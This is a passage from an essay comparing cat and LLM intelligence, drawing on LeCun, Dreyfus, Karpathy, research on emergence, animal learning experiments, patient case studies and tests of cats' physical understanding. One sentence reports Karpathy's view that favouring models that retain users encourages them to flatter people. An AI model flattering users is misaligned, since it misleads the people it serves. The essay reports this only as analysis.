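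Economos also noticed that "difference in kind" sounds more permanent than it is. By Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, but nothing about the one-armed man rules out a second arm. An LLM might likewise lack a mechanism that a cat has and that no amount of extra text would supply, but engineers might still be able to add it.

### What could close the gap

If LeCun is right, cats understand the physical world better than LLMs do. Scale could close the gap only if text contains enough information about how things fall, break and block one another, and if training a larger network to predict that text extracts the information. If scale did close the gap, the difference would be one of degree, or a superficial difference in kind if the ability appeared only above a certain size.

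More senses would close the gap if the network's way of learning were adequate but text left out too much. A system trained in the same way on video, sound and touch should then improve where a system with more text did not. A body would be necessary if watching were not enough either. A kitten that pushes a door and sees it swing open learns that its push moved the door, while a video of the same event may not show whether the push or a draught moved it. Giving the network control of a robot should then help more than giving it more video, provided the network can learn from what the robot does.

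LeCun thinks LLMs fall short because of how they work. If he is right, an LLM differs from a cat in kind, but a machine built to his design could close the gap without being alive.

The gap would be permanent only if understanding required something that no machine could have. Most defenders of the need claim don't have to claim this, since someone might build a machine that has to maintain itself. But if they define understanding as something only biological organisms can have, then giving a machine cameras, a robot body or a precarious power supply won't close the gap.

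### How far a tree will take you

Dreyfus, who argued that people find things relevant because of their needs and bodies, had already attacked the appeal to scale in the 1960s. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he blamed the field's confidence partly on a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that were so, a program that solves a simple puzzle would be the first step towards one that does everything a person can do. Dreyfus later compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flight to the moon.

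A monkey that climbs 30 metres up a tree does get closer to the moon, but only by just under a ten-millionth of the distance. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a forum post, makes the same point about climbing Everest. It also warns against refusing to work on anything except the final problem, since work on a neighbouring problem sometimes reveals what the hard one requires.

Dreyfus's comparison persuades us because we already know that trees stop growing and that reaching the moon takes a rocket. With a new method, nobody knows how far it can go. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, but Deep Blue beat the champion largely by the method of the early programs, searching through possible moves, on vastly faster hardware. That method was enough for chess but no help in folding laundry, so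 whether early success is a first step also depends on the goal.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) examines a common reason for thinking that scale can produce something new, which is that LLMs seem to gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, rather as ice suddenly melts as it warms. In one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

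Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has three digits, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and it gets credit only if all three are right. Its score is then the cube of its chance for each digit, so scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to chances of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. This is a fairly steady improvement, since the largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the middle one. Researchers have found that some other apparent jumps also disappear under a more gradual measure, although Krakauer and colleagues note that not everyone accepts this as a general explanation.

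Krakauer and colleagues don't think a jump in test scores would prove much. Emergence, as they use the word, requires a system to become organised in a way that allows a simpler description. For example, an engineer can use the pressure and mass of water to predict how it will flow through a pipe, without following individual molecules. For an LLM, the equivalent would be evidence that the network had reorganised itself around a few general variables and was using them to get its answers. Test scores can't show this, because a network might get the same scores from a huge collection of special rules. They call the reorganisation "more is different" and the collection of special rules "more is more".

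Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but it can't use what it does in one problem to think about another. A mathematician can explain a great deal with a few ideas. They regard this ability as the mark of intelligence and think nobody has yet shown it in LLMs.

By this standard it isn't clear that the cat is ahead. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which monkeys and people learned which symbols went together in two different contexts. Both could learn by trial and error, and researchers found that this produced similar patterns of neural activity in both. But people could also learn within minutes by being told the rule, which monkeys could not do, and presumably a cat couldn't either. An LLM can change what it does after a single written instruction,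 but Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown that an instruction reorganises an LLM the way it reorganised the human brain.

They admit that no theory predicts which tasks larger models will master and which need a change in the network's organisation. Until one does, Dreyfus's monkey is a good warning against assuming that progress will continue, but it gives no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point.

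### Shaped by hunger, shaped by text

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, proposes that we stop ranking cats and LLMs on one scale. His short 2025 essay, *The space of minds*, describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. He thinks LLMs are elsewhere in that space because different pressures shaped them.

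Animals evolved in a dangerous physical world, where they had to regulate their bodies, find mates, deal with rivals and explore. Karpathy traces fear, anger, the desire for status, curiosity and play to these pressures. LLMs learn mostly by imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving set problems, and companies increasingly favour the versions that keep the most users coming back, which he thinks encourages flattery. He calls the process commercial evolution.

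Karpathy argues that LLMs can be brilliant at one task and hopeless at a similar one because, unlike animals, they don't die when they fail. An animal faces many kinds of challenge, and failing at any of them can kill it, so evolution favours general ability. His example is counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which LLMs were notorious for getting wrong. A simpler explanation of that failure is that the network receives words as tokens, so it may never get the separate letters. Animals also have gaps in their abilities. A cat, for example, can run up a tree and then be unable to get down.

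Still, I agree with the general point that we shouldn't expect a system that learned from text to have a cat's pattern of strengths. It could be worse than a cat at an easy task and better than most people at a hard one.

The different origins of a cat and a language model don't show that only one of them understands. Octopuses and cats evolved their eyes separately, and both can see. If a laboratory could copy a cat molecule by molecule, the copy would have no ancestors and no kittenhood, but it would stalk a mouse just as well. Some philosophers would deny that its brain states were about mice, because they think that what a state is about depends on its history. They would need to defend that theory, not just point out that the copy came from a laboratory.

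A system's origin affects how we should interpret its behaviour, so systems with different origins need different tests. Hunger is a likely explanation when a cat cries by its empty bowl, because cats share ancestry with us, but training text written by many hungry people can fully explain why an LLM produces the sentence "I'm hungry". Similarly, a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding if the system may have encountered the question before.

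An enactivist could reply that the cat's present need to stay alive matters, not its ancestry. That is a better argument than one based on origins, but Karpathy's account of how the two minds arose doesn't establish it.

### Smarter at what?

If cats and LLMs have such different strengths, there is no single answer to which is smarter. The scores in this table are out of 10, invented for illustration, and assume the LLM has no robot body. The household weights favour the kinds of things a cat does all day, and the office weights those people use LLMs for.

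| Ability | Cat | LLM | Household weight | Office weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a cluttered room | 9 | 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Learning from one bad experience | 7 | 4 | 30% | 10% |
| Following a written request | 0 | 9 | 10% | 40% |
| Solving a mathematical problem | 1 | 9 | 20% | 40% |
| **Cat's total** | | | **5.9** | **2.0** |
| **LLM's total** | | | **4.7** | **7.8** |

The cat wins with the household weights and the LLM wins with the office weights, although their abilities are the same in both cases. The cat leads by 7 and 3 points on the first two abilities and trails by 9 and 8 on the others, so the result depends on how much weight each ability gets. The same one would win with every set of weights only if it did at least as well as the other on every ability.

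Giving each ability the same weight doesn't avoid the problem. With equal weights, the LLM wins by 6 to 4.25. But if someone replaces "getting around a cluttered room" with jumping, balancing and squeezing through gaps, and gives the cat 9 and the LLM 2 for each, the cat wins by about 5.8 to 4.7. Legg and Hutter's formula fixes the weights, but it depends on another disputable choice.

A total score also treats every difference as one of degree. The cat's zero for written requests counts as nine points fewer than the LLM's score, whether the cat is bad at reading or lacks any ability that could develop into reading. Someone who believes that an LLM has no point of view at all would raise the same objection to the LLM's scores.

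LeCun's claim is easier to assess when it is limited to the physical world, because it then leaves out most of these abilities. Even then, each skill needs to be assessed separately, because judging a jump is different from predicting in words what a dropped glass will do, and test results vary with the task. "Smarter than a cat" can be a useful summary once someone has said which abilities they mean, but otherwise two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is true.

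### Two ways to misjudge a mind

Scores like these also depend on how well an observer can recognise an ability in something very unlike a person. One common mistake is to see human traits that aren't there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to people's experience of everything through their own bodies and feelings, and to their capacity to imagine other points of view. These habits probably helped our ancestors deal with one another, but they also lead an owner to think a cat looks guilty about a broken vase when it may only be reacting to a raised voice. Karpathy writes that an LLM "deeply craves an upvote", which is vivid shorthand for what its training rewards, but a reader could easily take it literally.

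The opposite mistake is to deny a system an ability because it doesn't behave or work as a person does. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of this mistake. One is to assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability. In one test of self-recognition, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove the mark. An animal might fail because it doesn't recognise itself or because the mark doesn't bother it. This complicates comparisons of intelligence across species, because an animal's drives affect its score whether or not they affect what it understands.

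LLMs have no such indifference, as far as anyone knows, but other things can hurt their performance. In the analogy problems mentioned earlier, a model might be told that ABC becomes ABE and asked what MNO becomes. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that LLMs did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Holyoak and his co-authors replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which the LLMs of the time did badly without tools. People also have to keep track of the letters, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

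This kind of defence could excuse any failure unless someone tests it by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether performance recovers. Earlier researchers had found that LLMs did worse than people on a hard grammatical task, but they had tested the models without examples. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, to match the training that human volunteers had received, the models did as well as people or better.

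Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it reaches its answers in a different way from us. A network that has memorised a giant table of sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum outside the table, but one with a general method for addition can, even if no person uses that method. An LLM that predicts what happens when a glass slides off a shelf should be judged the same way, by whether its predictions are also correct for unfamiliar objects and shelves, and not by whether it forms anything like a mental picture.

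The philosopher Cameron Buckner named a related mistake in comparisons between people and animals "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability in human terms and then exaggerating how well humans do it. Penn and colleagues report that variety influences people's judgments of sameness, as it did the baboons', although most people still draw a sharp line between "all the same" and "not all the same". Comparing the baboons with a perfectly logical person may therefore exaggerate the difference. People can also exaggerate a cat's abilities by crediting it with a grasp of gravity because it jumps well, when its skill may not extend much beyond jumping. Anyone who demands that an LLM's knowledge transfer to new cases should demand the same of a cat's.

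Buckner also warned that one bias doesn't correct another. People who are tired of hearing that chatbots have feelings may become too ready to dismiss what chatbots can do. To avoid this, Millière and Rathkopf propose defining an ability without reference to physical material, then investigating whether a system has it. A defender of the need claim could fairly object that being alive depends on how a thing is organised as well as what it is made of, and leaving out the material doesn't answer that objection.

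## Whether thinking and wanting come apart in animals and people

If a cat's intelligence depends functionally on its drives, removing those drives should impair its thinking. Psychologists have tested this by withholding rewards for learning, and neuroscientists have studied mice and patients whose brains no longer produce normal motivation or emotion. Other researchers have removed the part of the brain that people most associate with intelligence to see which drives remain.

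### Learning a maze for nothing

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists thought a rat learned its way through a maze because food at the end strengthened its habit of taking the correct turn at each junction. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. On this view, a rat that never finds food in the maze should learn very little about it.

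Hugh Blodgett tested this in 1929 with hungry rats in a maze of six T-shaped junctions, which each rat ran once a day. One group found food at the end every time. Another group found nothing there for six days and ate in their home cages a couple of hours after each run. These rats kept taking wrong turns, as the theory predicted. On the seventh day they found food at the end of the maze, and on the eighth they made far fewer mistakes. They could hardly have learned six junctions from one meal, so they must have learned most of the route earlier.

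Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got the same result in 1930 with a maze that had fourteen junctions. One group of rats always found food, a second never did, and a third first found it on the eleventh day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* notes that the third group matched the first by the twelfth day, and according to Ormrod (2008) it then did better. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to hurry to an empty box. Psychologists call this latent learning because it stays hidden until the animal has a use for it.

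The rats that got no food still had some reward, though. Ormrod notes that they improved somewhat even without food, and *Tell me why* suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself. The rats were also hungry throughout, so Blodgett, Tolman and Honzik had removed the food but not the drive to eat.

Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt came closer to removing the drive, in an experiment that Tolman described in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948). They let rats eat and drink their fill before each run through a Y-shaped maze, which had food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. After a week they made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the next run, the hungry rats tended to head for the food and the thirsty ones for the water. They had learned where the food and water were while they were neither hungry nor thirsty, although here too they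 got a small reward, because each run ended with a return to a cage full of other rats.

In a similar experiment, rats that were very thirsty during training did not learn where the food was, and when they later became hungry, they still went to the water. Tolman thought that a strong need narrows what an animal learns. This complicates the need claim, because thirst made the water stand out for these rats, as an enactivist would expect, but also left them knowing less about the maze than rats that weren't thirsty.

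How much an animal learns without reward also depends on what it gets to do. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes Karn and Munn's comparison of five groups of rats. Some explored the maze before the food arrived, some only got used to being shut in, and one group had no preparation. The kind of preparation clearly affected how the rats learned once there was food to find. An animal can also know a route without having a map it can use however it likes. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves pooled the attempts to repeat Tolman's short-cut experiment and found little evidence for his belief that rats could work out short cuts they had never taken.

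### Monkeys with a pin, a hook and a hasp

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer put a mechanical puzzle with nothing inside into the cages of four rhesus monkeys and left it there for twelve days. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hasp, in that order. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle, already taken apart. When the researchers tested both groups, the monkeys that had practised opened the puzzle quickly and often, while the others rarely managed it. Adding food later made the practised monkeys worse at opening it, apparently because they went straight for the food and forgot the order.

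This looks like intelligence working without a drive, unless curiosity is itself a drive. Harlow and his colleagues treated it as one in the title of their article, *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive*. In another article that year, Harlow reported that monkeys gradually tired of a harder puzzle as they kept working at it, rather as a meal relieves hunger.

Curiosity probably does help animals survive, since a monkey that fiddles with everything will eventually learn to open a nut. But curiosity differs from hunger in the way that matters most to defenders of the need claim. A monkey without food weakens and dies, while a monkey without puzzles is at worst bored, and no one has found a level in its blood that falls until it gets another puzzle. If curiosity still counts as a drive, then a drive need not involve danger to the creature that has it, and the curiosity LeCun wants to build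 into his machines would count too.

The reply can also be made empty by assuming a new drive behind every action, such as a drive to do crosswords whenever someone does a crossword. Anyone who uses the word "drive" this way will never find intelligence without it, but only because of their definition. Harlow's monkeys show that learning doesn't need hunger, thirst or fear, but not that an animal interested in nothing can learn.

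### Mice that don't want their food

Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) interfered with wanting more directly in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*. They used mice with a genetic change that stops their brains from making dopamine, a chemical some brain cells use to signal to others. These mice barely move, and they starve to death next to food that ordinary mice love. The drug L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, lets them move and eat for a few hours.

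The researchers put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Since a mouse that doesn't move can't show what it knows, they gave some of the mice caffeine, which gets them walking and eating without supplying any dopamine. On caffeine, the mice chose between the arms at random, so judging by their choices, they had learned nothing. If they happened to enter the arm with the food, they ate all of it, although they were about three times slower to approach it than mice on L-dopa. Then the researchers gave them L-dopa, and on the first day the mice headed for the arm with the food.

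The mice must have learned where the reward was while they were on caffeine. Robinson and colleagues concluded that mice need dopamine to seek a reward, but not to like it or learn about it. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a comment published with the study, supports this interpretation. It identifies what the mice lacked without dopamine as "wanting", perhaps in the form of incentive salience, the process that turns a fact, such as food being on the left, into something that attracts the animal.

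The next experiment gave a less clear result. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave mice of the same kind two levers. Pressing the one under the blinking lights delivered a food pellet, and pressing the other stopped all food for 20 seconds. The ten mice had already learned to press levers while on L-dopa. For the next twelve days, five received caffeine before each session and five received L-dopa. Only the L-dopa group came to prefer the lever that delivered food.

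Then all ten mice had L-dopa for another twelve days. If the caffeine group had already learned which lever worked without showing it, they should have preferred it at once, as the mice in the maze had preferred the right arm. Instead, they improved gradually, much like beginners. They improved somewhat faster than the other group had, so they may have learned something earlier, but with five mice in each group it is hard to be sure.

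The results of the two tasks may have differed because of what the mice did after pressing the lever. Mice on L-dopa went to the food tray within five seconds on average. Mice on caffeine wandered off and seemed to come across the pellet by accident. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the delay may have been too long for these mice to connect the press with the food. They also allow that the caffeine might have interfered with learning, or that the mice weren't motivated enough to perform. When the researchers used a virus to restore dopamine mainly to one brain region, the dorsal striatum, thirteen other mice learned to use the levers as well as normal mice did.

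If the delay is the right explanation, wanting helps an animal learn by making it go and see what its action has done. Drives would then have quite an important role, since an animal that never checks what its actions have done will miss much of what they cause. But the role would be indirect, because anything else that took the mouse to the tray in time might work just as well.

The experiments separate wanting from knowing, but the mice needed food throughout, because the researchers kept them at about 85 per cent of their normal weight. A defender of the need claim can therefore say that the mice still had something at stake, even if they did nothing about it.

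### Following the conversation with nothing to say

People with akinetic mutism can sometimes describe what it is like to know where the food is and not want it, which mice can't do. They are awake, are not paralysed and still have their language, but they hardly move or speak. The usual cause is damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes or to deeper regions connected with it. Drugs that imitate dopamine have helped some patients, so the condition may have something in common with that of the mice.

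In 1983 Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who fell into this state after a stroke, and Francis Crick retold her case in *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994). She lay in bed looking alert and followed people with her eyes. She nodded at questions in a way that suggested she understood them, and she could slowly repeat words, but she never began a conversation. After about a month she had largely recovered. She said she had been able to follow what people were saying, but her mind had been "empty" and she hadn't talked because she had "nothing to say".

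The first half of her report counts against the view that understanding stops when wanting does, because she understood speech when she had no wish to answer it. Her nods at the time support what she said later. But her mind would hardly have been empty if she had been quietly thinking things over, so it seems she could take in what others said but didn't go on to thoughts of her own. Understanding a question may need much less motivation than wondering about something nobody has asked.

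One patient's memories are weak evidence. She was recalling a month in which her brain was not working properly, and people who recover from such states often remember little. Her stroke also affected more than her motivation. Even if her memories were perfect, they would only show that understanding can survive a loss of motivation, because she had spent decades before the stroke learning her language for the usual human reasons.

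### Cats without a cortex

Damage to the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, can leave a person unable to speak, plan or recognise objects. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews what animals can do without one. One of its examples is a 1976 study in which Bjursten and two colleagues removed the cortex from both sides of the brain in newborn kittens and watched them grow up.

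The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves, and females mated and looked after their young. The cats found their way around by sight and touch and seemed to move with purpose. The researchers also trained two of them to choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze by what they saw there, so the cats could learn as well as want things.

Losing the cortex did impair these animals. Merker describes similar results in rats, which researchers have studied more thoroughly. A casual visitor wouldn't notice anything odd about a rat without a cortex, but an expert could identify it from its posture and movements. It skips some of the usual steps in mating, loses some of its finer skills, and mothers its pups less well, though well enough to raise them. Whishaw (1985) noted that grooming survives without the cortex, while nest building seems to depend on it. That makes sense if the cortex matters most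 for tasks with many steps that an animal has to adapt to its materials.

The age at which an animal loses its cortex probably matters too, since a kitten's brain can reorganise itself as it grows. In the 1920s, Philip Bard removed the cortex and other parts of the forebrain from adult cats. Afterwards, a light touch could send them into what physiologists called sham rage. They hissed, arched their backs and bared their claws, but often failed to direct the attack at whoever had touched them. This is perhaps the nearest thing in these experiments to a drive without intelligence.

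The animals without a cortex from infancy are a less clear case, because they kept a good deal of intelligence. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by Oakley on rats that had lost 98.8 per cent of their neocortex, the main part of the cortex in mammals. They needed no more trials than normal rats to learn to run to food in a two-choice apparatus. The test was easy, and nobody would expect these rats to do as well on a harder one, but the result rules out the simple view that all thinking happens in the cortex and the rest of the brain produces only wants.

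Merker offers an explanation for why thinking and wanting are so hard to separate. A cat might be a little hungry and very thirsty, with a mouse within reach and a bowl of water across a busy road. Its best choice depends on how badly it needs each thing, where the mouse and the water are, and where its own body is. A brain that settled any one of these questions without the others would often choose badly. Merker proposes that circuits in and around the midbrain, far below the cortex, bring all three together. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, sex and defence, connects there with a structure that maps the cat's surroundings and turns its eyes and head towards a target.

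Merker's idea is only a proposal, but it fits the results of stimulating different parts of an animal's brain with electrodes. Stimulating this region tends to produce whole, natural-looking actions, such as exploring or defending, while stimulating areas above or below it more often produces fragments of those actions. If Merker is right, even the oldest parts of a cat's brain combine wanting with a simple sort of knowing. But even if vertebrates evolved to solve the problem this way, it doesn't follow that every solution must combine the two in the same place, or that the needs must be biological.

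### Elliot and the four decks

Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot in *Descartes' Error*, had a tumour behind his forehead. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, and his memory and language were good. But he could spend an afternoon at work deciding how to sort a pile of papers. He lost his job, put his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried against his family's advice and divorced again.

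Elliot talked about all this without distress. Damasio noticed that he himself was more upset by the story than Elliot was. When Damasio's team showed him pictures of burning houses and drowning people, Elliot said that things that had once moved him no longer did. In other tests, the team described awkward social situations and asked what a person could do about them. Elliot came up with plenty of sensible options and predicted the consequences of each, but then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

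So Elliot had the knowledge but couldn't turn it into a decision. His intelligence was intact if intelligence is what the tests measured, but he had lost a lot of it by Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about reaching goals. His case also can't show that the loss of emotion caused the bad decisions, because the frontal lobes do many things and the damage could have harmed his planning and his feelings separately.

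In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to look for the cause. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a fine.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Fines in every ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
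| Result after ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Players don't know any of this in advance. Most healthy people start with the $100 decks, A and B, and gradually switch to the other two as the fines add up. Patients with damage like Elliot's tended to keep choosing A and B until they had lost their money.

In 1997 the team measured small changes in sweating in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they began to avoid those decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad and said so, but they kept choosing them. Damasio interpreted the sweating as a somatic marker that acted before the players had consciously worked out which decks were bad.

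Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004, in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. The earlier study had judged what players knew mainly by asking what they thought was going on in the game. People often leave out half-formed opinions when they answer such a broad question. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose them. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. If they already knew which decks were better, there is no need to suppose that bodily signals guided their choices before they knew.

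Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' losses. Decks A and B look excellent for the first few cards because the big fines come later. A player has to form a preference and then abandon it, which patients with this kind of damage also have trouble doing in other tasks. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested the idea in 2005 by reordering the cards so that the fines came early. With no initial preference to unlearn, the patients did about as well as healthy people.

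In 2001, North and O'Carroll gave the Iowa gambling task to people with injuries high in the spinal cord, who had lost most of the feeling from their bodies, and they played as well as uninjured people. This is a problem for any theory in which good decisions depend on signals from the body. Damasio can answer that hormones and a major nerve from the internal organs bypass the spinal cord. He can also appeal to his "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates a bodily state without any change in the body at the time.

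These criticisms mainly weaken the claim that feeling comes before knowledge. They don't undermine the finding that three patients could say which decks were bad and still picked them. Those patients may have lacked a feeling that would have made the losses matter, or they may have been unable to break a habit, and the gambling task can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a person can pass a test of knowledge and fail to act on what they know, and an examiner who only asks questions won't detect that failure.

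### Brains that grew up wanting

A brain can evidently retain knowledge it isn't using, sometimes for weeks. This counts against the strictest form of the constitutive view, on which removing the wanting would also remove the understanding. It is only weak evidence that intelligence is separable from drives, because in all these cases the brain had developed with drives and may have needed them to gain that understanding.

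The dopamine-deficient mice come closest to an exception, since from birth they couldn't make dopamine. But they survived to be tested only because people gave them L-dopa every day, which made them seek food like other mice for a few hours. The kittens lost their cortex before they had learned much, but they kept the hypothalamus and with it their hunger. To settle the matter, researchers would have to raise an animal without any drives from birth and then test what it understood. This can't be done, because such an animal wouldn't suckle, and even if someone fed it through a tube, it would have no reason to look at or follow anything, or to try anything twice.

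That last difficulty could mean that a mind can't develop without drives, or only that animals have no other way to start developing one. A kitten has to find its own experience, and it goes looking because of its drives. Studies of animals and patients can't show what would happen if the experience came from another source.

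## What cats and machines do on tests of the physical world

An LLM gets its experience secondhand, from text that people wrote. LeCun thinks this has left it with a poorer grasp of the physical world than a cat has. That would be a serious failing only if cats grasp the physical world fairly well, which he more or less assumes. Psychologists have tested this for decades and found that cats are good at some physical problems and surprisingly bad at others.

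### Where the toy went

When a mouse runs behind a sofa, a cat that keeps watching the sofa seems to know that the mouse is still there. Psychologists call this object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. In the simplest test, someone hides food or a toy behind one of several screens while the cat watches, then lets the cat search. Vitale Shreve and Udell (2015), in *What's inside your cat's head?*, reviewed the research and concluded that cats solve this problem readily.

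Kittens develop object permanence early. In *The development of object permanence in the cat*, Gruber, Girgus and Banuazizi adapted eight tests from ones for children. Judging partly from three littermates followed over time, they found that kittens get as far in 24 weeks as children do in their first year. Unlike cats, children then go on to harder problems. Kittens raised in houses also advanced faster than kittens raised in cages, so experience matters. It even affects what a cat can see. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe kittens that grew up surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines and later couldn't detect lines in the other direction.

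Cats also forget hidden things quickly. In one experiment, 24 cats learned to find an object behind one of four boxes and then had to wait before searching. Their accuracy fell steeply over the first 30 seconds, and after a minute they did slightly better than chance. A cat that watches a sofa for ten minutes may be relying more on smells and scratching noises than on its memory of the mouse. But trained cats have remembered what they saw for up to ten minutes in a different kind of task, so the limit may depend on what they have to remember.

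A harder test requires the animal to work out a movement it didn't see. The tester puts food in a cup, passes the cup behind a screen, secretly leaves the food there and shows the animal the empty cup. By the age of two, children look behind the screen. Cats look in or near the cup, according to *Object permanence and working-memory in cats (Felis-catus)* (1994). Triana and Pasnak reported in 1981 that cats did better, but most later experiments have contradicted this finding.

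Doré and colleagues (1996), in *Search behavior in cats and dogs*, hid an object behind a screen and then moved both to a new place. The cats did well only if they could see directly that the object was no longer in its first position. With only an indirect clue, they searched the old position more than the new one, while dogs searched both equally.

These mistakes suggest that a cat may pass the easy test by going to the place where it last saw the object. This would require a memory for places, but little understanding of what hidden objects do. When cats had five covers to choose from, they searched where they had last seen the object disappear, or under the cover nearest to that place. This strategy works well for catching a mouse that stays where it hid.

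In 1992 Dumas made the harder test more like hunting. The cat looked through a clear section of a screen and saw a piece of food on a transparent string. As the cat walked towards the food, an opaque section blocked its view, and the food moved behind another screen. The 19 cats found the food in an average of 8.57 out of ten trials. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* counts this as a pass, but critics point out that the cats might have learned during the experiment which movements led to food.

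In the newest study, *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025) visited 18 cats at home and let each one pick its favourite toy, usually a small cactus. The cat's owner or a researcher then hid the toy in one of two boxes while the cat watched. Even on this easy test, 56 per cent of the cats didn't find the toy, and 42 per cent of those didn't try.

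The researchers also blocked the cat's view with a folder and swapped the boxes or only pretended to. When they took the folder away, the toy came out of either the box where the cat had last seen it or the other one. They expected the cats to take more interest in a toy from the wrong box, as babies do when something impossible seems to happen. Instead, the cats were more likely to play with the toy when it came out of the right box.

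A test that many cats don't attempt measures their interest in the toy as much as their knowledge of where it went. Forman and colleagues had already abandoned an earlier design because the cats walked up to a transparent barrier and sat down in front of it. A piece of cardboard over the barrier often frightened them away. This behavior doesn't show that cats don't know where toys go, but a fair account of the results must include the failures as well as the successes.

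### What the rattle means

Cats hunt by ear as well as by sight, so tests that use sound may suit them better. *Do cats (Felis catus) predict the presence of an invisible object* (Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which someone shook a closed container that held a loose wooden block, a speaker playing white noise, or nothing. The 31 cats in the analysis watched the noisy containers longer than the silent one. But they watched the container with the speaker about as long as the one with the block, so they may simply have liked the noise.

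The researchers then played a recorded rattle either in time or out of time with the shaking. This time 24 cats looked longer when the rattle was in time, and they kept looking longer after the container was still and quiet. This is harder to explain by a liking for noise. However, only seven cats touched the container with their noses after the matching rattle, compared with three in each of the other conditions, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

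In *There's no ball without noise* (2016), Saho Takagi and her colleagues tested 30 cats using a box containing metal balls and an electromagnet. When switched on, the magnet held the balls in place, so they didn't rattle when someone shook the box or fall out when someone turned it over and opened it. By switching the magnet on and off, the researchers could show each cat every combination of sound and outcome.

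| | Balls fall out | Nothing falls out |
|---|---|---|
| The box rattled | Expected | Surprising |
| The box was silent | Surprising | Expected |

If the cats had understood that a rattling box contains something, they should have looked longer when balls fell from a silent box or nothing fell from a rattling one. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), they looked longer at balls from a silent box than at balls from a rattling one. When nothing fell out, they looked longer if the box had rattled. But after a rattle, whether balls fell out made no difference to how long they looked.

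That missing difference is a problem because, in that comparison, the cats had heard exactly the same thing beforehand. The differences that did appear have simpler explanations. Cats may find a box more interesting if it has just rattled. Balls from a silent box are also new, whereas a cat that has heard them rattle for five seconds may have got used to them. Why Evolution Is True suggests, however, that a rattling box that then drops a ball may be fascinating enough to hide the effect.

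Takagi and her colleagues thought their results might show a rudimentary understanding of gravity, which seems too generous. A reader commenting on the article imagined a cat and a robot that can both jump through a hoop, the robot by measuring the forces and calculating each jump. On the Moon, the robot would get through on its first attempt and the cat would jump too far. The cat would probably adjust with practice, but its first mistake would show that it had learned how hard to push off on Earth, not how jumping depends on gravity.

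Some apes have had trouble with a similar problem, in which they hear someone shake two cups and have to choose the one with food in it. The 2015 study reports that only two of 12 chimpanzees and none of six orangutans passed, although five of eight gorillas did. The cats only had to look at a box, while the apes had to choose a cup, so these results don't show that cats understand rattles better than chimpanzees do.

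### A voice in the wrong place

Cats look more impressive when they have to keep track of a person. In *Socio-spatial cognition in cats*, Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues (2021) left each of 50 cats alone in a familiar room, with one speaker just outside the door and another inside, at least four metres away from the first. The cat heard its owner call its name five times from the speaker outside. Two and a half seconds later, one of the two speakers played one more call, in either the owner's voice or a stranger's. If the owner's voice came from inside, the owner seemed to have moved impossibly fast.

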